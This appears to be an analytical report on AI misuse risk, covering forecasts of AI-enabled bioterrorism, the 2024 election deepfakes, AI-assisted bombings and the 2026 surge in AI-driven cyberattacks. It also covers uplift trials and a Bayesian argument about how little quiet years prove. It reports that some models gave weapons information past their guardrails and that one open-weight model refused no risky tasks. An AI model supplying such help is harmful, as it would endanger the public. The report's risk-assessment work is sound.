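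Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, and the part about AI's abilities has held up fairly well. Transformer reports that in spring 2025 the non-profit SecureBio tested AI on practical laboratory problems that stump expert virologists, and OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts. That December, OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and a trial in which novices did the work found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can supply what Amodei called "all the missing pieces".

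Developers have only partly met his condition about guardrails. The large American companies train their models to refuse requests for help with such weapons. However, when the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction, 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making or planning a mass-casualty attack. CTC Sentinel published these results in July 2026. Someone refused by one model could therefore have turned to another, so guardrails alone are a poor explanation of why no attack has happened.

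No AI-enabled biological attack had happened when Transformer reviewed the subject in early 2026. Bergen's history of terrorists' chemical and biological weapons, published in CTC Sentinel that September, contains no case in which AI helped anyone make one. The efforts to misuse Claude that Anthropic said it had blocked that month may have been real attempts, but research that could lead to a weapon does not prove that someone wanted one.

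Plots of the older kind have continued. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor who was carrying material for making ricin and had links to Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan. Bergen mentions no role for AI in the case.

Chemical weapons are a similar case. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company working for a Swiss government institute, rewarded a drug-discovery program for finding toxic compounds instead of safe ones. Within hours it had proposed thousands of potential poisons. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar, pointed out that such a list does not mean anyone could make the compounds or that they would work. Bergen reports no attack that used such a list.

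A year without an attack is only weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because that outcome was nearly certain even at Righetti's higher estimate of about 1% a year.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The warnings about the 2024 elections concerned what people would do as well as what AI could do. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it.

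In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, Farid and McIsaac (2024) gave separate answers. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely" affect the election, though nobody knew how much. A few misled voters would make this true, so hardly any outcome could have refuted it.

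People have used deepfakes to mislead voters. Up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results in Britain, France, the United States or Europe more widely. Weeks before the American vote, the advocacy group Public Knowledge conceded in *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn’t Deepfakes* that the problems it had expected had not arrived, though they still might.

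The most detailed check is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections worldwide. They judged whether the makers of each case meant to deceive anyone and, if so, estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

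A review of 78 cases of AI use in elections found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to meet voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Four more cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political uses worldwide. Each deceptive item could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. In the American election, fact-checkers at the News Literacy Project found older kinds of misleading content, such as slowed-down or selectively cut video, seven times as often as AI-generated content.

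Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were judging their own forecast, and the results depend on their judgement of what each maker intended. The database also includes only cases that somebody noticed, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing, just as secret ricin plots are missing from the terrorism databases. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, but a list kept by the German Marshall Fund, which started a few months earlier, had only 133 entries.

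Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are for one item at a time, but part of the worry about AI is that one person could make thousands. They reply that the hard part has always been getting false content in front of people, and that those who believe it mostly agreed with its message already. More fakes would compete for the attention of the same partisans. They admit that this argument may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where voters already get as much false information as they want.

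*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how influencers, political consultants and others use AI, offers a different explanation. It found that these people often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because they want to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Both explanations fit the small effect of deepfakes in 2024, but they lead to different expectations. If voters' demand for false stories sets the limit, better AI will change little, but if fear of lawsuits or a damaged reputation sets it, deceptive use could grow quickly wherever that fear weakens.

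Warnings about AI and elections had been wrong before. People expressed similar fears before the 2020 American election, and again in 2023 when Meta released its language model LLaMA. Fears about doctored images go back at least to 1912, when a bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit photographs of people without their consent. These failed warnings are a good reason to doubt the next one of the same kind, but each is evidence mainly about the tools of its time. The review covers only 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish political misinformation from uses of AI that they consider real dangers, including nonconsensual sexual images and images of child abuse.

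### Two bombings and an insurgency

On 1 January 2025 an American soldier shot himself and blew up a rented truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, leaving seven other people with minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained information already available on the internet. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. He had asked an AI chat program about explosives, according to the criminal complaint against his alleged supplier.

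In both cases AI seems to have been a faster way to find information. Nobody has shown that either man would have failed without it, and the Las Vegas bomber had military training. Both chose a conventional weapon, as terrorists usually do, and neither killed anyone but himself.

There is better evidence that an organised group has adopted AI. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, and published her findings in July 2026. According to Bergen's summary in CTC Sentinel, the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had visited to give training in person. None of this work involved weapons of mass destruction. Bergen concludes that terrorists now use AI to plan operations, not only for propaganda.

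Interviews with 27 people who have left a group show that misuse can be missing from counts of incidents, since a roadside bomb carries no sign that AI helped to design it. The interviews cannot establish how many attacks AI influenced or whether it made them deadlier. The visits by Islamic State trainers suggest that one group can teach another to use AI. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, whom Bergen quotes, describe terrorists as "often capable adopters" of technology, though rarely pioneers. If so, terrorists will usually start using a tool some time after its release, and a lack of misuse soon after release will be weak evidence about what comes later.

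### The rise in cyberattacks

Among forms of AI misuse, cyberattacks are the clearest case of a quiet period ending. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage operation in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did much of the work. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the agents looked for weaknesses in computer networks, broke in, moved from system to system and analysed what they found. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and so has an interest in stressing the danger, but the basic fact comes from Anthropic, whose AI the spies were using.

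That was one operation by one group, but within a year similar tools were free to download. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing an organisation's defences, within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but by then others had copies. A count of ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, and 90% of them first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

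On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Officials could point to a surge in the discovery of software flaws. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

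Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). If the agency's dating is right, the rise had begun about two months before Horne described it as a prospect. Victims need time to notice and report a break-in, and investigators need time to work out how it happened, so the number of recorded attacks can stay low for a while after the danger has increased. The surge in discovered flaws was the more useful signal in early November because it did not depend on victims' reports.

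American agencies reported much the same. The FBI announced on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns around the world since at least October, with targets including government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal, state and local bodies that involved automated AI tools.

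The clearest numbers come from Japan, where businesses must report leaks of personal data to a regulator. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the counts of unauthorised access.

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
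| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Reports had averaged fewer than 200 a month from April to August. At that pace the regulator would have received about 100 in the first 16 days of October, but it received more than eight times as many. The leaks since April affected a cumulative 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, because many people had their data leaked several times. The true number of breaches is probably higher, since the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

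The hazard was changing, so a forecast for October based on the record up to August would have been badly wrong. The change showed up quickly because criminals attempt cyberattacks all the time, and a better tool therefore affects thousands of attempts within weeks. Serious attempts at a biological attack are so rare that an equally large improvement in the tools might not show up in the record for decades.

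The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An automated attacker can search exhaustively, learn at once from each failure and run on many targets at the same time, so a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years now turns up in minutes. The agency added that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the FBI notice, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

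The NCSC's forecast for 2027 has come partly true ahead of time. Attacks are more frequent, and they are more effective in that each takes less time and money. They are not yet harder to detect, because the new tools leave obvious traces. The NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

The number of attacks that AI was responsible for is much less certain. The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no count of incidents. Officials attributed most of the widespread technology failures in the United States that autumn to technical faults, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks in Japan as "powered by AI tools", while Xinhua's account of the regulator's figures does not mention AI. Reports may also have clustered because one flaw affected many companies, or because news of the first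 large leaks led others to check their own systems.

At the earlier pace, about 100 reports would have arrived in October, so one or more new causes account for roughly 730 of the 830 received. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, which attackers began to misuse in August, shortly before the British rise began. Investigators could measure AI's share more directly by publishing how many break-ins left traces of these tools, which should be possible as long as the tools remain easy to detect.

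## Do the reasons nothing happened before still hold with AI?

For cyberattacks, the record up to August 2026 stopped being a useful guide within weeks, because AI made a common crime faster and cheaper. Whether the same could happen with nuclear or biological attacks depends on why they have been so rare. If would-be attackers lacked skill, AI may now supply it, and the rarity of attacks before AI loses most of its value as evidence. If few people wanted to attack, or those who did could not get the materials, AI changes less and the old record still applies.

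The argument is easier to check as a formula. Because the hazard rate for a deliberate catastrophe is roughly the product of ability, willingness and success,

**new hazard rate = old hazard rate × change in people able × change in willingness × change in success rate**

The absence of catastrophes before AI puts an upper limit only on the hazard rate in those years. Applying that limit to future years means assuming that the three changes multiply to one, leaving the rate unchanged.

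If attacks were rare because few people wanted to carry them out, AI could still make them more common by giving more people the ability, without making anyone more willing. Suppose one capable person in a million tries each year. If the number of capable people grew from 100,000 to a million, attempts would go from about one every ten years to about one a year.

| Danger | What mainly held it back | Could AI supply what was missing? | Does the old record carry over? |
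| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist nuclear bomb | Few serious attempts, and no material for those who tried | Not the material | Mostly |
| Deliberate epidemic | Very few people wanted one | The skill, perhaps, but not the wish | As a rate per capable person, not as a total |
| Anthrax and similar weapons | Groups that wanted them lacked skill and organisation | Partly | Weakly |
| Small poisonings | Guns and bombs were easier | Only if AI made poison the easier choice | Mostly |

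AI can explain how a nuclear bomb works, but it cannot make uranium or plutonium. Even for al-Qaeda, the main problem was getting the material rather than the knowledge. AI might help thieves or smugglers plan, but most of the reasons nuclear terrorism hasn't happened still hold. This is harder to judge for biological weapons, where skill mattered more.

### Righetti's six factors

Righetti estimated the risk from lone attackers using six factors, so readers can see which ones AI would change. He regards the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI because he left out governments, larger groups and non-contagious weapons.

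He first estimated how many people have a relevant education and enough money. American universities award about 2,600 doctorates a year in laboratory biology. He multiplied that by 16 years of graduates, by the 60% who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives about 90,000 people, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. By comparison, 20 million people have a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million have neither qualification.

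The next factor, the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimated from bomb plots, past biological cases and a survey that about half of plotters give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those willing to spend a month, 32% would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. The experts he surveyed thought a science graduate had a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. Most successes would therefore come from the few who persist. AI would have to speed up the first months of work a great deal to help the many who soon quit.

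Someone who could succeed in a working laboratory might still fail to set one up, or get caught. Most of Righetti's interviewees thought these practical obstacles were smaller than those in the laboratory. He also reasoned that anyone able to finish the laboratory work is probably better than average at the rest, and raised the success rate to account for this.

Willingness is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. Righetti estimates it at 0.3 per million for trained biologists and much lower for everyone else.

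He estimates the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He bases the final factor, the 2.5 million deaths, on natural epidemics since 1600.

His scenario with AI assumes a randomised trial has found that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It also assumes that graduates using AI can write an attack plan that scores 7 out of 9 with judges chosen by the US national security community. Where AI would change a figure in the table, the second number is the value with AI.

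| | Trained biologists | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected capable attempts a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

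Adding the bottom row gives 0.0077 attempts a year without AI and 0.056 with it. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of causing an epidemic, AI raises the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.1%, close to the 1.05% that Righetti got by simulating many combinations of values. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, he estimates that the annual risk would be 1.3%, with 52,000 expected deaths a year.

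Trained biologists account for about three quarters of the expected attempts without AI but only a fifth with it. Most of the increase in risk comes from AI raising people's abilities. That alone would bring the annual risk to about 0.7%, and the assumed doubling of willingness among people outside biology accounts for the rest of the increase.

Righetti's headline figures may be too low for two reasons. First, they are medians, but someone who is unsure whether a risk is 0.02% or 1.4% should act on the average, which the high values pull upwards. If his results roughly follow a log-normal curve, the averages are more than double the medians, at about 0.35% a year without AI and 2.5% with it. Second, he gives the practical success rate of people without a doctorate as 50% in his text but uses 26% in his tables. With 50%, the central estimate with AI would be about 2% a year.

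Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median annual risk rose from 0.1% without AI to 0.6% with it, and the estimates with AI ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%. Among the experts alone, the median rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, mainly because they expected AI to make 350,000 people capable rather than 981,000. Righetti had shown all of the reviewers his reasoning beforehand, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

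### Which numbers come from the quiet record

Most of these figures would be the same even if there had been ten biological attacks since 2001. The number of people comes from education statistics, the number of deaths from natural epidemics, and the chances of laboratory success and of an epidemic largely from expert opinion.

Past attempts are only partial evidence of the practical success rate. Of 82 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, 21 (26%) succeeded. Righetti compared this rate with other evidence, such as how often lone attackers give away their plans.

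The estimate of willingness depends far more on the historical record. Righetti started from his count of two comparable cases in 30 years, which he converted to 0.01 per million people a year. Neither person tried to cause an epidemic, so even counting them requires a judgement about what they would have done with more skill. He also looked at attempts to assassinate US presidents, which occur at a rate of about 0.08 per million Americans a year. His estimate for science graduates lies between these two rates, and his estimate for trained biologists is ten times higher because they know the option exists and are more likely to succeed.

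He allows that the true rate for each of these groups could be ten times lower or higher. If the same uncertainty applied to everyone, the annual risk with AI would be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. This hundredfold range is much wider than the sevenfold increase he attributes to AI. The lack of past catastrophes therefore matters a lot in his model, but he uses it to estimate the least certain number.

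### What a larger group of forecasters expected

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, reached particular abilities.

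The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect that before 2030. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. By their own estimates, the experts should then have raised their forecast fivefold.

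They probably didn't really think so. In a separate question, the experts gave a forecast assuming that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. That would be far more alarming than a good test score, yet their median forecast was 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5%. When the institute surveyed another group later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. People's answers to "what if" questions about AI are probably better evidence of the direction of a change than of its size.

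The questions about safeguards are more informative, because the experts compared the same scenario with and without safeguards. In the version with them, developers would keep advanced models private and protect them against users who try to trick them, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, these measures together lowered the median forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the increase due to AI. So even if AI removed the skill barrier, these experts thought that governments could replace much of it with a barrier to materials. However, the lower forecast assumes that both measures are in place, and today's models refuse requests too inconsistently to meet the first condition.

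### Trials of the skill barrier

Researchers can test directly whether AI removes the skill barrier by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. They call the difference uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use AI instead of other tools.

RAND, an American research institute, ran an early trial with models available in 2023. It randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and AI, and judges scored the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports results from 15 teams and no significant uplift. The *p*-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial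 could have detected only a very large effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) reasonably described the whole field as young, often speculative and limited in its methods.

Later models helped people more with tasks that can be done at a desk. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3, with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. In its 2025 trial, results with Claude Opus 4 were 2.53 times those without AI, and results with the smaller Sonnet 4 were 1.70 times those without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without biological training on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and 47 were from scientific or technical fields and could program. Those with AI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

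Laboratory work is different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

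Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks that formed the core of the work. The researchers had also asked 77 forecasters to predict these numbers, and Parry, Williams and colleagues published the comparison in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Completed the core tasks with the internet only | Completed them with AI |
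| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how soon it would help novices in the lab. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. In one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

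The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers' pooled estimate is that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

By a standard calculation, the difference in the core tasks could be anywhere from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not crossed Righetti's threshold of 10 percentage points, at least for novices with eight weeks.

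The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not. They would also have advantages that the participants lacked, such as more time, practice with AI and the choice of whom to ask for help. More than half of the internet group kept human cells growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge therefore seems easier to pick up alone than the older accounts of failed weapons programmes suggest.

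After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in success rates thus led to roughly double the original estimate of 0.3%. This link is much weaker than in Righetti's model, partly because the forecasters' question included laboratory accidents, which do not depend on novices learning to make a virus.

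The trial's models are now more than a year old, and newer evidence is more limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Beam, and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so the trial measured what Beam adds to AI that people already have, rather than what AI adds to the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

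Automation could change the result more than better advice would. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reports that AI agents have beaten the median human expert on laboratory automation tasks, and that AI systems have planned and run physical experiments by themselves. A person who can hand the bench work to a machine needs much less manual skill. The review adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can check the answers, an effect that the trial of 153 novices could not measure.

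### Would people who gained the skill use it?

Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel in September 2026, takes the unusual view that the old fears were hype but the new ones may not be. After the anthrax letters, US vice president Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The fear of terrorists with such weapons helped lead to the invasion of Iraq, and Bergen estimates that about 200,000 Iraqi civilians were killed in the war and the civil war that followed. Yet in 25 years terrorists produced only crude weapons. He now thinks AI and advances in biology could lower the barriers that stopped them.

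Part of his evidence is that terrorists are often educated. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. This doesn't help his case much. Such people were already available during the decades of failure, so AI would have to supply something their degrees did not.

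His better evidence is about the technology. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which the scientists then made. The viruses do not cause disease and might be useful for killing harmful bacteria, but the work showed that AI can help design a working virus. The scientists were professionals in a well-equipped laboratory, though, and Bergen himself writes that such work is highly complex and needs special facilities.

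He also finds the new alarm more credible because it comes from the heads of AI companies and not from politicians. These executives know their own systems, but the trials are better evidence than their warnings. A company can gain from a reputation for building powerful technology, and its leaders have no special knowledge of what terrorists want.

Bergen's general point still holds despite these objections. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw a tendency in American planning before Pearl Harbor "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Politicians exaggerated one danger in 2002, but that is not evidence about a different technology in 2026.

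Other scholars doubt that terrorists would choose biology even if it became easier. Bergen reports that Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in May 2026 that terrorists typically favour accessible and reliable technologies. This is consistent with Byman and Subrahmanian's view that terrorists adopt technologies rather than pioneer them, and with the plotters who abandoned their chemical plans and chose a bomb instead.

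One reply is that AI might make biological weapons more accessible and reliable. It would have to make them much more so, since a gun works on the first day and a virus might take months to produce and then fail. For someone who wants to kill dozens of people, a gun will probably remain the better choice whatever AI can do. The case for a gun is much weaker for someone who wants to kill millions, because no gun or bomb they could get would do it. Such people are extremely rare, but the preferences of typical terrorists are weak evidence of what they would choose. Terrorists also usually copy methods that others have already used, but this is not very reassuring, because the first successful epidemic attack might itself be a catastrophe.

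The third argument for calm is that many people already have the relevant skills, yet biological attacks are still extremely rare. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, said that most people do not want to commit terrorism.

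This is good evidence, and a rough calculation shows how good. If Righetti's 150,000 trained biologists had been available throughout the past 25 years and none had tried to start an epidemic, that would be 3.75 million person-years without an attempt. By the rule of three, the rate would then be at most about 0.8 attempts per million biologists a year. This excludes the top of Righetti's range, 3 per million, but not his central estimate of 0.3.

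The biologists' restraint cannot rule out a rate of 0.8 attempts per million capable people a year. That limit is reassuring for 150,000 people but much less so for a million. If AI made 981,000 people capable and they tried at that rate, there would be an attempt about every 15 months. If each attempt had a one in five chance of causing an epidemic, the risk of an epidemic would be about 15% a year.

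It is also uncertain whether biologists' restraint is evidence of how other people would behave. Righetti assumes that people without biological training would be much less willing than biologists to attempt this kind of attack, even with AI. Amodei expects the opposite. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than about novices, which fits Righetti's view better. If the people whom AI made capable of an attack were just as willing as Righetti thinks biologists are, at 0.3 per million a year, his model would give a risk of about 6% a year instead of 1%.

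## How should an estimate of AI misuse risk change after a few quiet years?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in the four years since, nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI. That record is strong evidence against the prediction of an almost immediate catastrophe, but it barely helps in choosing between the lower estimates of risk that most experts hold.

### What four quiet years can settle

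Righetti put the chance of an epidemic attack at 0.15% a year without help from future AI and 1.0% a year with it. Suppose we want to learn from quiet years alone which rate applies now. A quiet year has a probability of 99.85% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one, so each quiet year favours the lower rate by a ratio of just 1.0086. The ratios for separate years multiply, so after *t* quiet years the total is about e^(0.0085*t*), where 0.0085 is the difference between the rates. For the evidence to reach 10 to 1, we need

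***t* = ln 10 / (0.0100 − 0.0015) = 2.303 / 0.0085 ≈ 270 years**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Four quiet years give a ratio of 1.035. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2022 should now give the higher one a 49% chance.

If the higher rate is right, waiting is also a bad way to find out, because the chance of going 270 years without an attack at that rate is under 7%. A single attack would favour the higher rate by 6.7 to 1, which is about as much evidence as 220 quiet years would give for the lower rate.

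The same four years are much stronger evidence against a higher forecast. Suppose someone said at the end of 2022 that the chance of such an attack was 40% a year. The probability of four quiet years would then be 0.6⁴, or 13%, compared with 96% at a rate of 1.0%. Four quiet years are therefore about 7 times as likely under the 1.0% estimate, and someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely should now give the 40% forecast about a 12% chance.

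| Forecast annual chance | Probability of four quiet years | Quiet years needed to favour 0.15% by 10 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 13% | 5 |
| 20% | 41% | 10 |
| 10% | 66% | 22 |
| 5% | 81% | 46 |
| 1.0% | 96% | 270 |

The lowest and highest annual estimates from Righetti's reviewers were 0.1% and 3.3%. Even with estimates that far apart, it would take about 70 quiet years for the evidence to favor the lower one by 10 to 1.

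### Why four calendar years overstate the test

These calculations give the quiet years too much weight because they treat every year since 2022 as an equal test. AI models in 2023 could supply only some of the knowledge an attacker would need, and did so unreliably. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in tests, the company's 2025 models were still well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Would-be attackers have therefore had the most worrying systems for only a small part of the four years.

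Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate was 0.15% in the first year and has doubled every year since.

| Year | Annual rate | Share of the first four years' exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 53% |
| 5 (still to come) | 2.4% | 107% |

If the annual chance of an attack was 0.15% in the first of four quiet years and doubled each year after that, more than half of the four-year risk fell in the latest year, and the coming year would carry more risk than the first four combined. The four quiet years are then equivalent to less than two years at the current level of danger. The chance of four quiet years is 98% if the rate doubled annually and 99.4% if it stayed at 0.15%, so the record is very weak evidence for a constant rate. Yet the chance of an attack in the next four years is about 30% if the doubling continues and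 0.6% if the rate never changed.

Nobody knows whether the hazard is doubling, but some of AI's abilities are growing faster than that. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured the longest hacking tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. These rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, and since 2024 the length has doubled every 5.7 months. If the hazard of a catastrophic cyberattack grew at that pace, the latest of four years would account for 77% of the total hazard over the period. But ability is only one factor in the hazard. AI may hardly have changed the danger of a terrorist nuclear bomb, where the main obstacle is getting the material, so for that danger it is still reasonable to give each calendar year equal weight.

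Plots also take time. A lone terrorist who started on the day ChatGPT came out and took the average of 1,900 days to be caught would be arrested in February 2028. Even if plots took only a year, the quiet record in the doubling example would not yet include the outcomes of plots that began in year 4, the year with 53% of the exposure.

Safeguards have changed along with the models. Anthropic put looser safeguards on its weaker models, mostly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, and much stricter ones on its recent models. Most users have therefore had either a weak model that answered fairly freely or a strong one that often refused. Strong models that refuse nothing are newer. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. It was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks.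 According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it refused none of the risky tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The period without a catastrophe since a model like that became available is only about six months.

### What moves the estimate faster than waiting

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity, such as the number of attempts, that would change before a catastrophe. Five of these indicators can change a risk estimate much faster than years without a catastrophe can.

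| Indicator | Result that should raise the estimate | Result that should lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of attempts | More confirmed attempts for a given number of users, especially by skilled people who clearly want to kill | Few or none, even though investigators search harder and more people use AI |
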